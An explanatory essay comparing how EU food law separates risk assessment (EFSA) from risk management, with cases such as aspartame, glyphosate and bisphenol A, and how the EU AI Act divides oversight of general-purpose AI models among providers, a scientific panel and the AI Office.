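# Separating risk assessment from risk management: EU food law as a model for AI oversight

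## What is the difference between assessing a risk and managing it?

Risk assessment is the scientific estimate of what harm may occur, how likely it is and how severe. Risk management is deciding what to do about the risk, weighing that estimate against law, costs, values and other factors. For example, a toxicologist assesses a risk by working out how much of a sweetener a person can eat every day without harm, and a ministry manages it by deciding whether soft drinks may contain the sweetener. Throughout the process, assessors, managers, industry and the public exchange information about the risk, which is known as risk communication. In EU food law, the whole process is called risk analysis.

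Risk assessment and risk management can fail independently. An assessment can get the facts wrong, and a decision based on a sound assessment can still be unfair, extravagant or unlawful. If one office does both jobs and publishes only the result, outsiders cannot tell whether it rejected a ban because it found the danger small or because it found the ban too expensive. One remedy is conceptual separation, in which the office keeps its scientific findings distinct from its policy choices in its reasoning and documents. A more drastic remedy is institutional separation, which gives assessment and management to different bodies. The EU did this for food in 2002, when it created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to assess risks and left the decisions to others. That arrangement is a possible model for overseeing advanced AI.

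The classic statement of the distinction is the US National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known in the field as the Red Book, which predates the EU model. The Red Book recommended keeping assessment and management conceptually separate but advised against handing assessment to a separate body.

### Why Congress asked for a study

During the 1970s American agencies began to regulate chemicals that might cause cancer and other slow-developing diseases. The evidence was clear for a few substances, such as asbestos, but sparse and indirect for many more. Scientists, industry and public-interest groups soon criticized the agencies' procedures for estimating the danger. In his covering letter Frank Press, the Council's chairman, listed saccharin, nitrites in food, formaldehyde in home insulation, asbestos and air pollutants among the subjects of disputed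 decisions.

Congress wanted to know whether the government should separate analysing risks from making policy, whether a single organisation could assess risks for every regulator, and whether regulators could all use the same guidelines. The Council appointed a committee of fourteen, mostly academics and consultants, with members from the United Auto Workers and the chemical firm American Cyanamid. It worked from October 1981 to January 1983 and looked mainly at cancer and at four regulators: the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

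These agencies were already familiar with the idea of keeping science and economics apart. In the 1970s, EPA staff had recommended that the agency analyse health data on pesticides independently of economic impact. The committee added a standard vocabulary and an account of where in an assessment the scientific evidence is insufficient.

### The four steps of an assessment

The committee divided risk assessment into four steps, which its opening chapter, *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, describes in detail.

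1. Hazard identification: can the substance cause the harm at all?
2. Dose-response assessment: how does the frequency of the harm change with the dose?
3. Exposure assessment: how much of the substance do people take in, how often and for how long?
4. Risk characterisation: given all this, how much harm should one expect, and how uncertain is the estimate?

Studies of exposed people give the most convincing evidence that a hazard exists, but they are hard to do. The risk is often low, the disease may appear decades after the exposure, and people are exposed to many chemicals at once. For a new substance, no one would want to wait for people to fall ill before assessing it. Assessors therefore rely mainly on animal experiments, supported by quick laboratory tests for genetic damage and by a chemical's resemblance to known carcinogens.

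Animal experiments are less useful for the dose-response step. In the usual design of the time, experimenters gave one group of animals the highest dose it could tolerate, gave a second group half that dose, and left a third group unexposed. Such a test is good at showing that a chemical causes tumours, but it yields only one or two points on the dose-response curve, far above any dose people are exposed to. The assessor has to extrapolate from those points to lower doses, and then from rats or mice to humans.

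Exposure depends on diet, habits and circumstance. People generally inhale more of a solvent in a small closed room than outdoors, for example, and assessors may need to consider children or pregnant women separately. Risk characterisation combines the exposure estimate with the dose-response estimate. It involves no further science, though assessors still have to decide which groups of people to combine.

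An assessment can also stop after hazard identification, and much public confusion comes from mistaking that step for a full risk assessment. In July 2023 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified the sweetener aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". On the same day JECFA, an expert committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), reaffirmed that it was safe to eat within the existing limit. The joint press release, IARC's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023), explains that the two findings are compatible. IARC grades the strength of the evidence that an agent can cause cancer under any kind of exposure, while JECFA estimates the probability of harm at given levels of exposure.

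### A worked example: the limit for aspartame

The limit in question is an acceptable daily intake, or ADI: the amount of a substance that a person can consume every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk to health. For aspartame it is 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. EFSA's *Scientific Opinion on the re-evaluation of aspartame (E 951)* (2013) gives the starting point, a dose of 4,000 mg per kilogram per day at which long-term toxicity studies in animals showed no adverse effect. The conventional next move is to divide by an uncertainty factor of 100:

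4,000 mg/kg ÷ 100 = 40 mg/kg per day

40 mg/kg × 70 kg = 2,800 mg per day for a 70 kg adult

A can of diet drink holds 200 to 300 mg of aspartame, so this adult would need to drink more than nine to fourteen cans a day to go over the limit, assuming no other source.

The uncertainty factor of 100 used for aspartame is a default rather than an experimental result. It combines a factor of 10 for the possibility that humans are more sensitive than the test animals with another factor of 10 for differences among humans. EFSA's 2026 draft guidance keeps this default for substances on which assessors lack specific data, according to the UK's Committee on Toxicity. The 70 kg adult is also a default, but the committee explains in *Draft guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* that default body weights are meant to be typical, while uncertainty factors tend to err on the side of caution.

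| Element | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Dose without adverse effect in animals | 4,000 mg/kg per day | Measurement |
| Uncertainty factor | 100 | Convention, deliberately cautious |
| Acceptable daily intake | 40 mg/kg per day | Arithmetic on the two values above |
| Adult body weight | 70 kg | Convention, based on survey data |
| Permitted foods and maximum levels | Varies by food | Decision of the risk manager |

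Someone who wanted more protection might argue for a factor of 200, which would lower the ADI to 20 mg/kg without any new data. Toxicology alone also cannot define "appreciable".

The actual assessment involved more than this division. EFSA's panel could not exclude harm to developing animals at doses below 4,000 mg/kg. It attributed this effect to phenylalanine, an amino acid that the gut releases from aspartame, and judged that human data were a better guide than animal data. It then modelled blood levels and found that intakes up to the ADI, on top of an ordinary diet, would not raise phenylalanine above the clinical guideline for protecting fetuses. The panel therefore kept the ADI at 40 mg/kg, now supported by human evidence. This ADI does not apply to people with phenylketonuria, who have to keep to a diet low in phenylalanine.

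Setting an acceptable daily intake (ADI) does not authorise the use of an additive in any product. The Commission and national authorities decide which foods may contain an additive and at what level, as EFSA's *Aspartame* page sets out. They are supposed to keep consumers below the ADI, but they decide how far below and what label the foods must carry.

### Where policy enters the science

The factor of 100 is an example of what the Red Book calls an inference option, a choice among scientifically plausible assumptions where data are missing. The Red Book lists 25 points in hazard identification where an assessor may have to make such a choice, and 13 more in dose-response assessment. One such choice is whether to count benign tumours equally with malignant ones. Some benign tumours probably turn malignant and some probably do not, so counting them all makes a chemical look more dangerous.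 Another is which study should prevail when one finds an effect and an equally good one finds none.

The choice of method can affect a risk estimate more than the data do. An earlier Council report applied three mathematical models to the same experiment to estimate the dose of a carcinogenic nitrosamine that would give cancer to one rat in a million. Two models gave doses of 0.03 and 0.04 parts per billion, while the third gave 2.7, ninety times the lowest figure. The method of scaling a dose from animals to humans could also change the calculated risk by a factor of up to 35.

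A bigger experiment could not easily settle the matter either. The largest study on record used 24,000 animals and was designed only to find the dose that raises tumour incidence by one per cent. Regulators often worry about smaller risks, between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. In that range several curves fit the observations about equally well, and biology rules out some of them but does not show which of the rest is correct.

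The main objection to this distinction is that risk assessment, the supposedly scientific half of the work, also involves value judgements. An assessor makes one, for example, by preferring the most cautious model because public health deserves the benefit of the doubt. The committee conceded that the mixing of science and policy in assessment "cannot be eliminated", and that a scientist's choice may blend fact, experience and personal values in a way even the scientist cannot separate.

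The committee distinguished two kinds of policy. Risk assessment policy governs the choice of inference options and should be the same for all similar substances. Risk management policy deals with the particular case, including what the substance is worth, who would pay for controls and what the public will accept. The committee could tolerate risk assessment policy inside an assessment as long as assessors stated it openly. It thought risk management policy would ruin an assessment, because an agency could pick cautious assumptions for chemicals it wanted to ban and lenient ones for chemicals it wanted to spare, and even the suspicion of this would discredit the result.

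This is a good answer to the charge of manipulation but a weaker one to anyone who disputes the general assumptions, because a rule that applies equally to every chemical can still be too strict or too lax for all of them.

### What the committee recommended

Most of the ten proposals in the *Recommendations* chapter put this answer into practice. The leading one is that agencies maintain "a clear conceptual distinction" between assessing risks and considering what to do about them. Before deciding whether to regulate a substance, an agency should write a full, publicly available assessment in which it states the inference options it used and acknowledges the gaps in the data.

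An independent panel of scientists should then review the assessment before the agency announces any plan, since agencies are less receptive to criticism once they have committed themselves. Panel members could not work for the agency or review substances in which they or their employers had a substantial interest. Their criticism would be public but not binding. The agency would keep the authority to act and the duty to explain its actions.

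All agencies should also follow uniform guidelines that name a default for each inference option and allow departures on scientific grounds. A permanent Board on Risk Assessment Methods would draft the guidelines and leave the final choice to the government. The board would not assess individual chemicals. Committee members disagreed about what it should do where scientists were divided. Some wanted it to name the best-supported option, while others thought this would be policy presented as science. Press's letter was somewhat reserved about the proposal, which would have placed the board within the Academy.

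The same letter announced "no radical changes" in organisation. The committee saw incomplete data as the basic problem, and moving the assessors to a separate organisation would not produce more data.

### The case for and against a separate body

Others had wanted radical changes. A bill by Representative William Wampler, H.R. 638, would have created a National Science Council of fifteen full-time scientists, whose decisions on disputed scientific questions would bind the agencies. The American Industrial Health Council, an industry group, preferred a panel of fifteen part-time experts whose findings the agencies could rebut. Supporters of these proposals argued that regulators slant the science to suit decisions they have already made, and that years of litigation have taught them to overstate their case. They added that agencies struggle to recruit first-rate scientists, and that several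 agencies may assess the same chemical separately and reach inconsistent results.

The chapter *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment* gives several arguments against moving assessment to a separate body. Assessment involves policy choices, so a separate body would be making those choices and would have to become politically accountable for them. Regulators and assessors also need to talk. An assessor cannot estimate exposure under a proposed rule without knowing the rule, and a regulator who sees only the final number may not understand how uncertain it is. A separate body would have its own timetable and priorities, which would delay decisions. The regulatory agency would also still need its own scientists to interpret the assessments.

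The committee could draw on past experience. In 1970 Congress had placed OSHA's health experts in a separate research institute, hoping to shield them from politics, and the committee observed delays and poor communication in that arrangement. The FDA had tried something close to a science court only once, when a board of three independent scientists heard a technical dispute about aspartame. The parties quarrelled over the board's membership and objectivity, and the process took more than a year. The board had been convened to settle the science, but it ended up addressing approval, which is a management question. It concluded that the FDA should not approve the sweetener, and the agency's commissioner overruled it.

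A joint assessment of formaldehyde by government scientists from several bodies went better. Scientists accepted it, but the agencies still regulated formaldehyde differently, which the committee considered proper.

This evidence is thin, as the committee acknowledged. It found no clear advantage in any one structure, but it compared a handful of dissimilar programmes, mostly from the 1970s, and relied heavily on its members' own experience. It also chose not to examine other countries, because their political institutions differed too much from American ones. Its verdict against a separate body is therefore an informed judgement about the US federal government in 1983, and carries less weight for a new authority in a different political system.

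### After 1983

The 1983 Red Book advocated a distinction between risk assessment and risk management, though many people now believe it called for separate institutions. D. Warner North, who had sat on the committee, corrected that reading a decade later at a workshop recorded in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993). He said one could argue that practice had since gone too far in keeping assessors and managers apart. He also complained that agencies rarely used their freedom to depart from the defaults, even in major decisions where better evidence was available.

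The Red Book's three parts were research, assessment and management, according to the National Academies' *Revision of 1983 Framework To Incorporate Ecological Risk Assessment*. Communication became part of the scheme in the 1990s, through expert consultations that FAO and WHO held for the Codex Alimentarius Commission, their joint body for international food standards. EU food law took the now familiar triad of assessment, management and communication from there.

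The Council returned to the objection about values in *Understanding Risk* (1996). The report proposed that the people who would use the result, or live with it, help frame the problem from the start, and that analysis and deliberation inform each other throughout, rather than experts finishing their analysis and then translating it for everyone else. This goes further than the Red Book. Written defaults make an assessor's assumptions visible, but they do not help if the assessor has studied the wrong harm or left out the people most exposed to it.

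*Science and Decisions* (2009), a review for EPA, took up the same concern more cautiously. Its committee kept the four steps, which numerous agencies and expert committees had adopted by then, but gave more attention to how an agency formulates the problem and decides which options to compare before those steps begin. Ecological risk assessors had introduced a similar planning step in the 1990s, in which managers consult assessors and other interested parties about goals, options and the scope of the work. Managers thus gained a recognised say in what assessors study, while the conceptual distinction of 1983 remained.

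## How does EU food law divide the two, and how has that worked?

EU food law gives risk assessment to EFSA and risk management mainly to the Commission and the member states. The EU chose this arrangement after a crisis in which scientific advisers had worked too closely with the officials they advised.

### From the BSE crisis to the General Food Law

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease of cattle. In March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably spread to people, in whom it causes variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. By March 2011, 175 human cases had been reported in the UK and 49 elsewhere, according to the European Commission's *REFIT evaluation of the General Food Law* (2018). A ban on British beef exports lasted almost ten years, and BSE measures cost the EU budget a net €6.9 billion between 1996 and 2006.

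Scientific committees already advised the Commission, but the one that dealt with BSE served the department that managed the beef market. A European Parliament inquiry found that national governments had read the scientists' warnings selectively, and that scientists who thought the precautions inadequate had been obstructed. The Commission reorganised its committees in 1997, but they still had too few people and no budget of their own. They also could not take up a question unless the Commission asked. In 1999 dioxin got into Belgian animal feed, and it took about six months to identify the businesses and products affected.

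In January 2000 the Commission's White Paper on Food Safety announced an overhaul of EU food law. Two years later the Parliament and the Council adopted Regulation 178/2002, the General Food Law, which created EFSA.

### What the law requires

Article 3, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2000)716* (2002), defines risk assessment and risk management. Assessment has four steps, which closely match those of the Red Book. Management is defined as "distinct from risk assessment" and means comparing possible policies and choosing among them after consulting the people affected.

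Article 6 sets different standards for the two tasks. Assessors must use the available scientific evidence and work in an independent, objective and transparent way. Managers must take the assessment into account, and EFSA's opinions in particular, along with "other factors legitimate to the matter under consideration". This open-ended category includes social, economic, ethical and environmental factors, tradition, and whether inspectors could enforce a rule. Managers therefore have to consider an EFSA opinion but do not have to follow it.

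Article 7 makes precaution a tool of risk management. Managers may take provisional measures only if an assessment shows that harm is possible but the science remains uncertain. The measures must be proportionate, and managers must review them within a reasonable time.

Articles 22 to 42 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002) deal with EFSA. Its mission is to provide scientific advice on anything that directly or indirectly affects food safety, and to communicate about risks. Scientific panels, each covering its own subject, write the opinions. The Commission, the Parliament or a member state can request an opinion, and EFSA can also start work on its own initiative, which the old committees could not do. Panel members declare their interests every year and again at each meeting. EFSA must publish its opinions, including minority opinions, and the information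 behind them. It can withhold confidential material, but not its conclusions about foreseeable health effects.

### One question from start to finish

A company that wants to sell a new sweetener first compiles a dossier of safety studies, which for a new additive costs between €0.25 million and €1.8 million, according to the European Commission's evaluation. The Commission then asks EFSA for an opinion and explains the scientific issue. EFSA can propose changes to an unclear request or refuse the request.

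A working group of panel members and outside experts prepares a draft. If data are missing, EFSA can "stop the clock" on its deadline while the company supplies them. The panel on food additives then adopts the opinion by majority vote. Commission officials may attend, and may clarify points when invited, but the law forbids them to try to influence the discussion. EFSA publishes the opinion immediately after the vote. If the evidence is good enough, the opinion contains an acceptable daily intake, as it did for aspartame.

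The Commission then drafts a measure listing the foods that may contain the sweetener and the maximum level in each. It submits the draft to the Standing Committee on Plants, Animals, Food and Feed, where officials from the member states vote. Approval requires a qualified majority: at least 15 of the 27 states, together representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

The process is slow. In the years before the evaluation, EFSA's part alone averaged 673 days for food additives. Several member states also complained that they had no say in how the Commission worded its questions to EFSA, although they had to vote on the eventual measure. This is a weakness because an assessment that answers the wrong question is little use to them when they vote.

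### What managers owe an opinion they reject

The General Food Law does not specify what managers must do when they disagree with the scientists. The EU's Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, addressed this in its *Pfizer* judgment (T-13/99) of September 2002. The dispute predates EFSA, but the principle still applies. Segnana (2002) describes the case in *The Precautionary Principle*.

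Farmers were feeding the antibiotic virginiamycin to animals to make them grow faster. Denmark banned the practice in 1998 because bacteria in the animals might become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and thought the Danish data did not justify a ban. The Council nevertheless banned virginiamycin throughout the EU that December, and Pfizer, the world's only producer, sued.

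Pfizer lost the case. The judges held that the committee's role was only to advise, since "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority". The institutions could act without proof of harm, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. If they disregarded an opinion, they had to give specific reasons "of a scientific level at least commensurate with that of the opinion". The Council met this standard partly because it had drawn on evidence in the committee's opinion.

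In *Taking Reasoning Seriously*, Paskalev (2012) finds this approach attractive because judges can check whether a decision follows from the evidence without redoing the science. The rule is hard to meet for a manager who disputes the scientific findings, but easier for one who accepts them and decides on other grounds. For example, EFSA gave a favourable opinion on the claim that glucose contributes to the body's energy metabolism, but the Commission refused to let companies put the claim on labels because it conflicted with accepted nutritional advice. The Commission gave this reason in the preamble to its decision and did not need to rebut EFSA's science.

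### Glyphosate: a clear assessment and a divided vote

Glyphosate, the active substance in the weedkiller Roundup, was already controversial when its approval came up for renewal in 2023. In 2015 IARC had classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans, while EFSA had concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. They disagreed partly because IARC included commercial weedkillers that contain other ingredients, while EFSA concentrated on the pure substance. The European Commission attributes the disagreement mainly to the difference between identifying a hazard and assessing a risk, as with aspartame. That difference doesn't fully explain it, because EFSA had also judged glyphosate unlikely to be a carcinogenic hazard.

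In July 2023 EFSA completed a new assessment of glyphosate and identified no "critical areas of concern" that would prevent renewal, according to a Commission text published by EUbusiness (2023). The Commission proposed a ten-year renewal, but on 13 October the standing committee reached no qualified majority for or against it. The proposal went unchanged to an appeal committee, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to authorise glyphosate for a further 10 years*, and on 16 November that committee also reached no qualified majority.

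Spain, Poland and Sweden were among the states that voted to renew glyphosate's approval, while Austria, Croatia and Luxembourg voted against (*EU Commission to renew glyphosate approval after vote deadlock*, Food Safety News, 2023). Germany, France, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands abstained. Together they have more than half of the EU's population, so their abstention alone ruled out a qualified majority for or against. The law then required the Commission to decide before the old approval expired in mid-December. It renewed the approval for ten years, with conditions, and cited the safety assessments by EFSA and the European Chemicals Agency as its basis (European Commission, 2023).

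Risk assessment worked here in that EFSA delivered a conclusion in time for the vote. Risk management worked less well, because governments that abstained avoided responsibility for an unpopular decision and the Commission defended the result by pointing to the scientists.

EFSA calls a problem a "critical area of concern" only if it affects all the proposed uses of a substance. The campaign group Safe Food Advocacy Europe objects in *The EC adopts the renewal of glyphosate for 10 years* (2023) that EFSA found a high long-term risk to mammals in 12 of the 23 proposed uses and did not consider consumers' dietary risk. Risk managers can respond to such findings by restricting particular uses, but a politician who reads only the headline conclusion could easily miss them.

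The dispute is now in the courts. The General Court heard a challenge to the renewal in spring 2026 and had not ruled by 30 October, according to one of the claimants in Agir pour l'Environnement's *Glyphosate : une décision juridique portée disparue ?* (2026). In September another group brought a separate case accusing the Commission of refusing to carry out a final judgment on glyphosate's approval, according to Aurelia Stiftung's *Glyphosat* (2026).

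### Bisphenol A: when the assessors disagree

With glyphosate, the EU's assessors largely agreed and its politicians did not. Bisphenol A (BPA) divided the assessors. Manufacturers use it in some plastics and in the linings of food cans, and small amounts pass into food. In 2015 EFSA set a temporary limit of 4,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day. In April 2023 it cut this to 0.2 nanograms, a twenty-thousandth of the old figure. The German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) arrived at 200 nanograms:

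200 ng/kg ÷ 0.2 ng/kg = 1,000

Most of the gap comes from a disagreement about what counts as harm. EFSA's panel started from an increase in a type of immune cell in mice, which it thought could lead to allergic inflammation and autoimmune disease. It calculated an equivalent human dose of 8.2 nanograms per kilogram and divided by an uncertainty factor of 50, which gives roughly 0.2 nanograms. BfR did not accept that the change in immune cells was good evidence of harm to people. It relied on reduced sperm counts in animals, which appeared at higher doses. In the Red Book's terms, this choice of effect is an inference option, and it changed the result far more than any uncertainty factor did.

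Article 30 of the General Food Law requires EFSA and the national body to either resolve such a disagreement or publish a joint document explaining the contested points. EFSA published one with BfR and another with the European Medicines Agency, which also rejected EFSA's reasoning. The procedure made the disagreement easy to understand, but it provides no way to decide who is right.

Risk managers still had to act. In December 2024 the Commission, with the member states' backing, banned BPA in most materials that touch food. The ban is easier to defend as a cautious choice under uncertainty than as the only conclusion the science allowed, because two public bodies had examined the evidence and disagreed with EFSA.

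### The 2018 evaluation and its critics

The European Commission's evaluation, the most thorough official review of the system, was favourable, though the Commission is itself the system's main risk manager. EFSA grew from 63 staff in 2003 to 434 in 2015, and it usually answered urgent requests within days or weeks. It had issued more than 4,500 scientific opinions, and national bodies had diverged from it in only 11 cases, four of which remained unresolved. EU risk managers had seldom departed from its opinions, and had explained why when they did.

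These are mostly measures of activity and agreement. The Commission acknowledged that it could not measure directly whether food had become safer, because more reported incidents might mean either worse food or better inspection. A count of divergences also doesn't measure their importance, so BPA would add only one or two to the total.

One of critics' three main complaints about the system concerns experts' ties to industry. Some campaign groups want EFSA to exclude anyone with any link to industry funding. Others, including some member states, reply that the rules are already so strict that EFSA loses good people. In one selection round, EFSA rejected 34 candidates because of their interests, even though they met its scientific standard. It also depends on a small pool of experts, 69 per cent of whom come from six countries. A stricter policy would probably increase public trust, but it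 would make the shortage of experts worse.

Another complaint is that EFSA relies on studies that applicants pay for. The Commission defends the principle in the *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)179* (European Commission, 2018). It argues that companies should have to prove their products are safe, and that taxpayers should not pay for studies that help a company market a product. EFSA has no laboratories, and if it commissioned the studies itself, it would probably have to use the same contractors. This is a reasonable answer on cost, but it does not remove the worry that a company might leave out an unfavourable study, or that outsiders cannot check data they are not allowed to see.

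The remaining complaint is that managers present political choices as science. The evaluation contains some evidence of this at national level. Member states gave 23 examples of measures they had justified by the precautionary principle, but they cited persisting scientific uncertainty, which the law requires, for only three. They had reviewed only about half. Paskalev also sees the opposite danger. If politicians feel bound to follow a finished assessment, the scientists' assumptions may decide a political question before any politician has considered it.

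Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since March 2021, was the EU's reply. It kept the rule that applicants pay but opened their evidence to scrutiny:

- Companies and laboratories must notify EFSA of the studies they commission for an application, which makes it harder to drop an inconvenient one.
- EFSA publishes the studies early in the process, except for confidential parts, and asks the public for other relevant data.
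- The Commission can ask EFSA to commission studies to verify disputed evidence, and can send inspectors to the laboratories.

The reform dealt mainly with the second complaint. It gave risk managers a general plan for communicating about risk, but did not change how member states vote or how fully they must explain a decision.

It also changed who oversees EFSA, though not EFSA's basic role. The original management board had 14 members chosen for their competence, plus one from the Commission. Since 2022 every member state has had a seat, alongside members representing the Commission, the Parliament, and consumer and food-chain groups. This gives governments a greater stake in EFSA and, in principle, more opportunity to influence it. The board appoints the experts but does not write or approve their opinions.

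### The medicines agency as an alternative

The EU divides the work differently for medicines. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses a drug's quality, safety and efficacy and recommends whether the Commission should authorise it. EMA's experts weigh the drug's benefits against its risks, so they can recommend a cancer drug that damages the heart if it prolongs patients' lives long enough. An EFSA panel assessing a sweetener does not weigh the pleasure of a diet drink against a small risk.

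The Commission still makes the legal decision on a medicine and must explain in detail any departure from EMA's opinion. Member states appoint the members of EMA's main scientific committee, whereas EFSA recruits its panel members individually through open calls. EMA is a separate institution from the Commission, but its experts do some work that would count as risk management under food law.

This is easier to justify for medicines than for most food risks. The patient who might suffer side effects is usually the one who might benefit, and clinical trials can measure both. With a pesticide, farmers gain from better harvests while consumers and wildlife bear much of the risk. Toxicologists can estimate that risk, but they have no special authority to decide whether better harvests justify it.

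## How does the EU AI Act divide the two?

The EU AI Act has no equivalent of EFSA. It leaves the first risk assessment of the most capable AI models to the companies that build them. A panel of independent scientists advises the European Commission and can warn it about a model, and the Commission decides what to do.

These rules apply to general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build them into many systems. The strictest duties apply only to models with systemic risk, which is a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market or society. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The Commission can designate other models with equivalent capabilities or impact,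 as *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains.

| Who | Main tasks | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Provider (the company) | Assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | 55 |
| Scientific Panel | Advise on risks, classification and evaluation methods; send qualified alerts | 68, 90 |
| AI Office | Request information, evaluate models, request measures, prepare fines | 91 to 93, 101 |

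### Companies assess their own models

Under the EU AI Act, an AI company does both risk assessment and risk management. It judges its own evidence, chooses its own safeguards and needs no authorisation to release a model. A food company pays for its own safety studies, but EFSA judges the results.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show compliance with the Act, introduces some separation inside the company. Providers must allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk, described in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026): oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. People other than those who manage a risk therefore also check how well it has been managed. This is a modest form of conceptual separation, since all of them may answer to the same management.

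*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from several campaign groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers. The signatories object that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The law already allows the AI Office to check, so their complaint is largely about its capacity to do so.

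### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A company that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and in serious cases the Commission can have a model removed from the market. The same office therefore works on both risk assessment, which includes evaluating models, and risk management, which includes restricting their sale.

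The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act a few days before these powers took effect. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but left Article 55 unchanged. Its preamble describes no change to qualified alerts or to the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. The regulation also widened the office's supervision of AI systems built on such models and simplified the fees member states pay for consulting the panel's experts.

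### Who runs the Scientific Panel?

Article 68 of the Act provides for the panel, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) contains the detailed rules. The European Commission selects up to 60 experts after an open call, for renewable two-year terms. The members recommend a chair and a vice-chair by simple majority, and the Commission appoints them. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, provide the secretariat. The secretariat manages conflicts of interest, and the panel needs its agreement to adopt rules of procedure.

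The Commission also assigns the panel's work. After consulting the chair, it can appoint a rapporteur to lead each task and two contributors. The panel might, for example, advise on whether a model has systemic risk or help develop a benchmark. National authorities can also ask for the panel's help, but they have to apply through the AI Office, which can refuse a request it considers unnecessary or disproportionate.

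The risk manager thus picks the assessors, assigns much of their work and supplies their staff, whereas EFSA has its own management board and employees. The Act gives panel members some protection, since they may not seek or take instructions from anyone and can start work on their own initiative. Whether that is enough will depend partly on how the Commission treats members who criticise it, because it decides whom to reappoint after two years.

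### How an alert works

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal, reasoned warning to the AI Office about a general-purpose AI model. The panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Members can begin preparing an alert at any time without asking the Commission.

Suppose that some members see signs that a new model is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. They could draft an alert from published research. If at least three members wanted a hearing with outside experts or companies, the chair could ask the secretariat to organise one. Getting hold of the developer's unpublished test results would be harder:

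1. An officially appointed rapporteur writes a request, showing that the panel cannot do its task without the information and is asking for no more than it needs.
2. At least a third of the members authorise the request, which means 20 of 60.
3. The AI Office decides within two weeks of receiving the complete request whether it is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it refuses, it must tell the panel why.
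4. If it agrees, the Commission can demand the information from the company. Only the rapporteur and contributors may see the reply, for a limited time, and the AI Office can still deny them access if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality.

The alert needs a simple majority of all members, or 31 of 60. If it relied on confidential test results, at most three of those 31 would have seen them, and the rest would have to trust their colleagues' judgement.

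The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. If it asks the panel for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the panel supplies it. Before acting, the office informs the AI Board, which represents the member states.

The AI Office could meet the two-week limit just by deciding to send the company a list of questions, and the Implementing Regulation sets no date for finishing an evaluation or imposing a measure. The regulation also doesn't require the office to explain why it has closed an alert, although the office must give reasons for refusing an information request. EU judges have not yet had to decide whether the *Pfizer* judgment's duty to give scientific reasons applies when the office closes an alert.

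The panel can therefore decide alone whether to send a warning and what to put in it. It cannot compel a company to provide evidence or change a model, or compel the AI Office to act.

### Where the roles mix

Panel members can also take part in the Commission's own work. The Commission can appoint one of them to evaluate a model on its behalf. If the AI Office acts on an alert, the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise on the measures. The same person could help write an alert about a model, evaluate the model and then advise on restricting it.

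The Implementing Regulation contains a partial safeguard. Before appointing a member to evaluate a model, the Commission must consider whether this would affect the member's impartiality in any current panel task. If it would, another member takes over that panel task. The Regulation has no specific check of this kind for members who advise on measures.

Mixing the two has practical advantages, since people who understand a model's dangers are well placed to judge whether a proposed safeguard would work. But, as the Red Book's committee feared, an expert who already favours a particular restriction may choose assumptions that support it.

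Members' pay also depends on the Commission's priorities. They receive a fee for acting as rapporteur or contributor on a task the AI Office has requested, but the regulation provides no fee for an alert they prepare on their own initiative, which might discourage them from spending weeks on one.

### Independence, publication and confidentiality

During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission has some discretion over which contracts to allow, and the rule does not exclude former employees of providers. Members must declare any interest that could reasonably appear to compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close family, and keep the declaration up to date. The AI Office can dismiss members who break the rules.

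The secretariat publishes members' names, CVs and declarations, along with the panel's opinions and recommendations. It can withhold an opinion that would disclose trade secrets, confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union". The last exception is vague. The regulation does not mention minority opinions, which EFSA has to publish. It also does not name qualified alerts among the documents the secretariat must release, so the public might never hear of an alert that the AI Office had closed.

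Members sign a declaration of confidentiality and must follow the Commission's rules on classified information. Some secrecy is easier to justify here than for most food studies, because a detailed account of how a model helps an attacker could help other attackers.

### The dispute over national quotas

At least four-fifths of the panel, or 48 of 60 members, must be nationals of EU member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of these 30 countries should have at least one member and may have no more than three.

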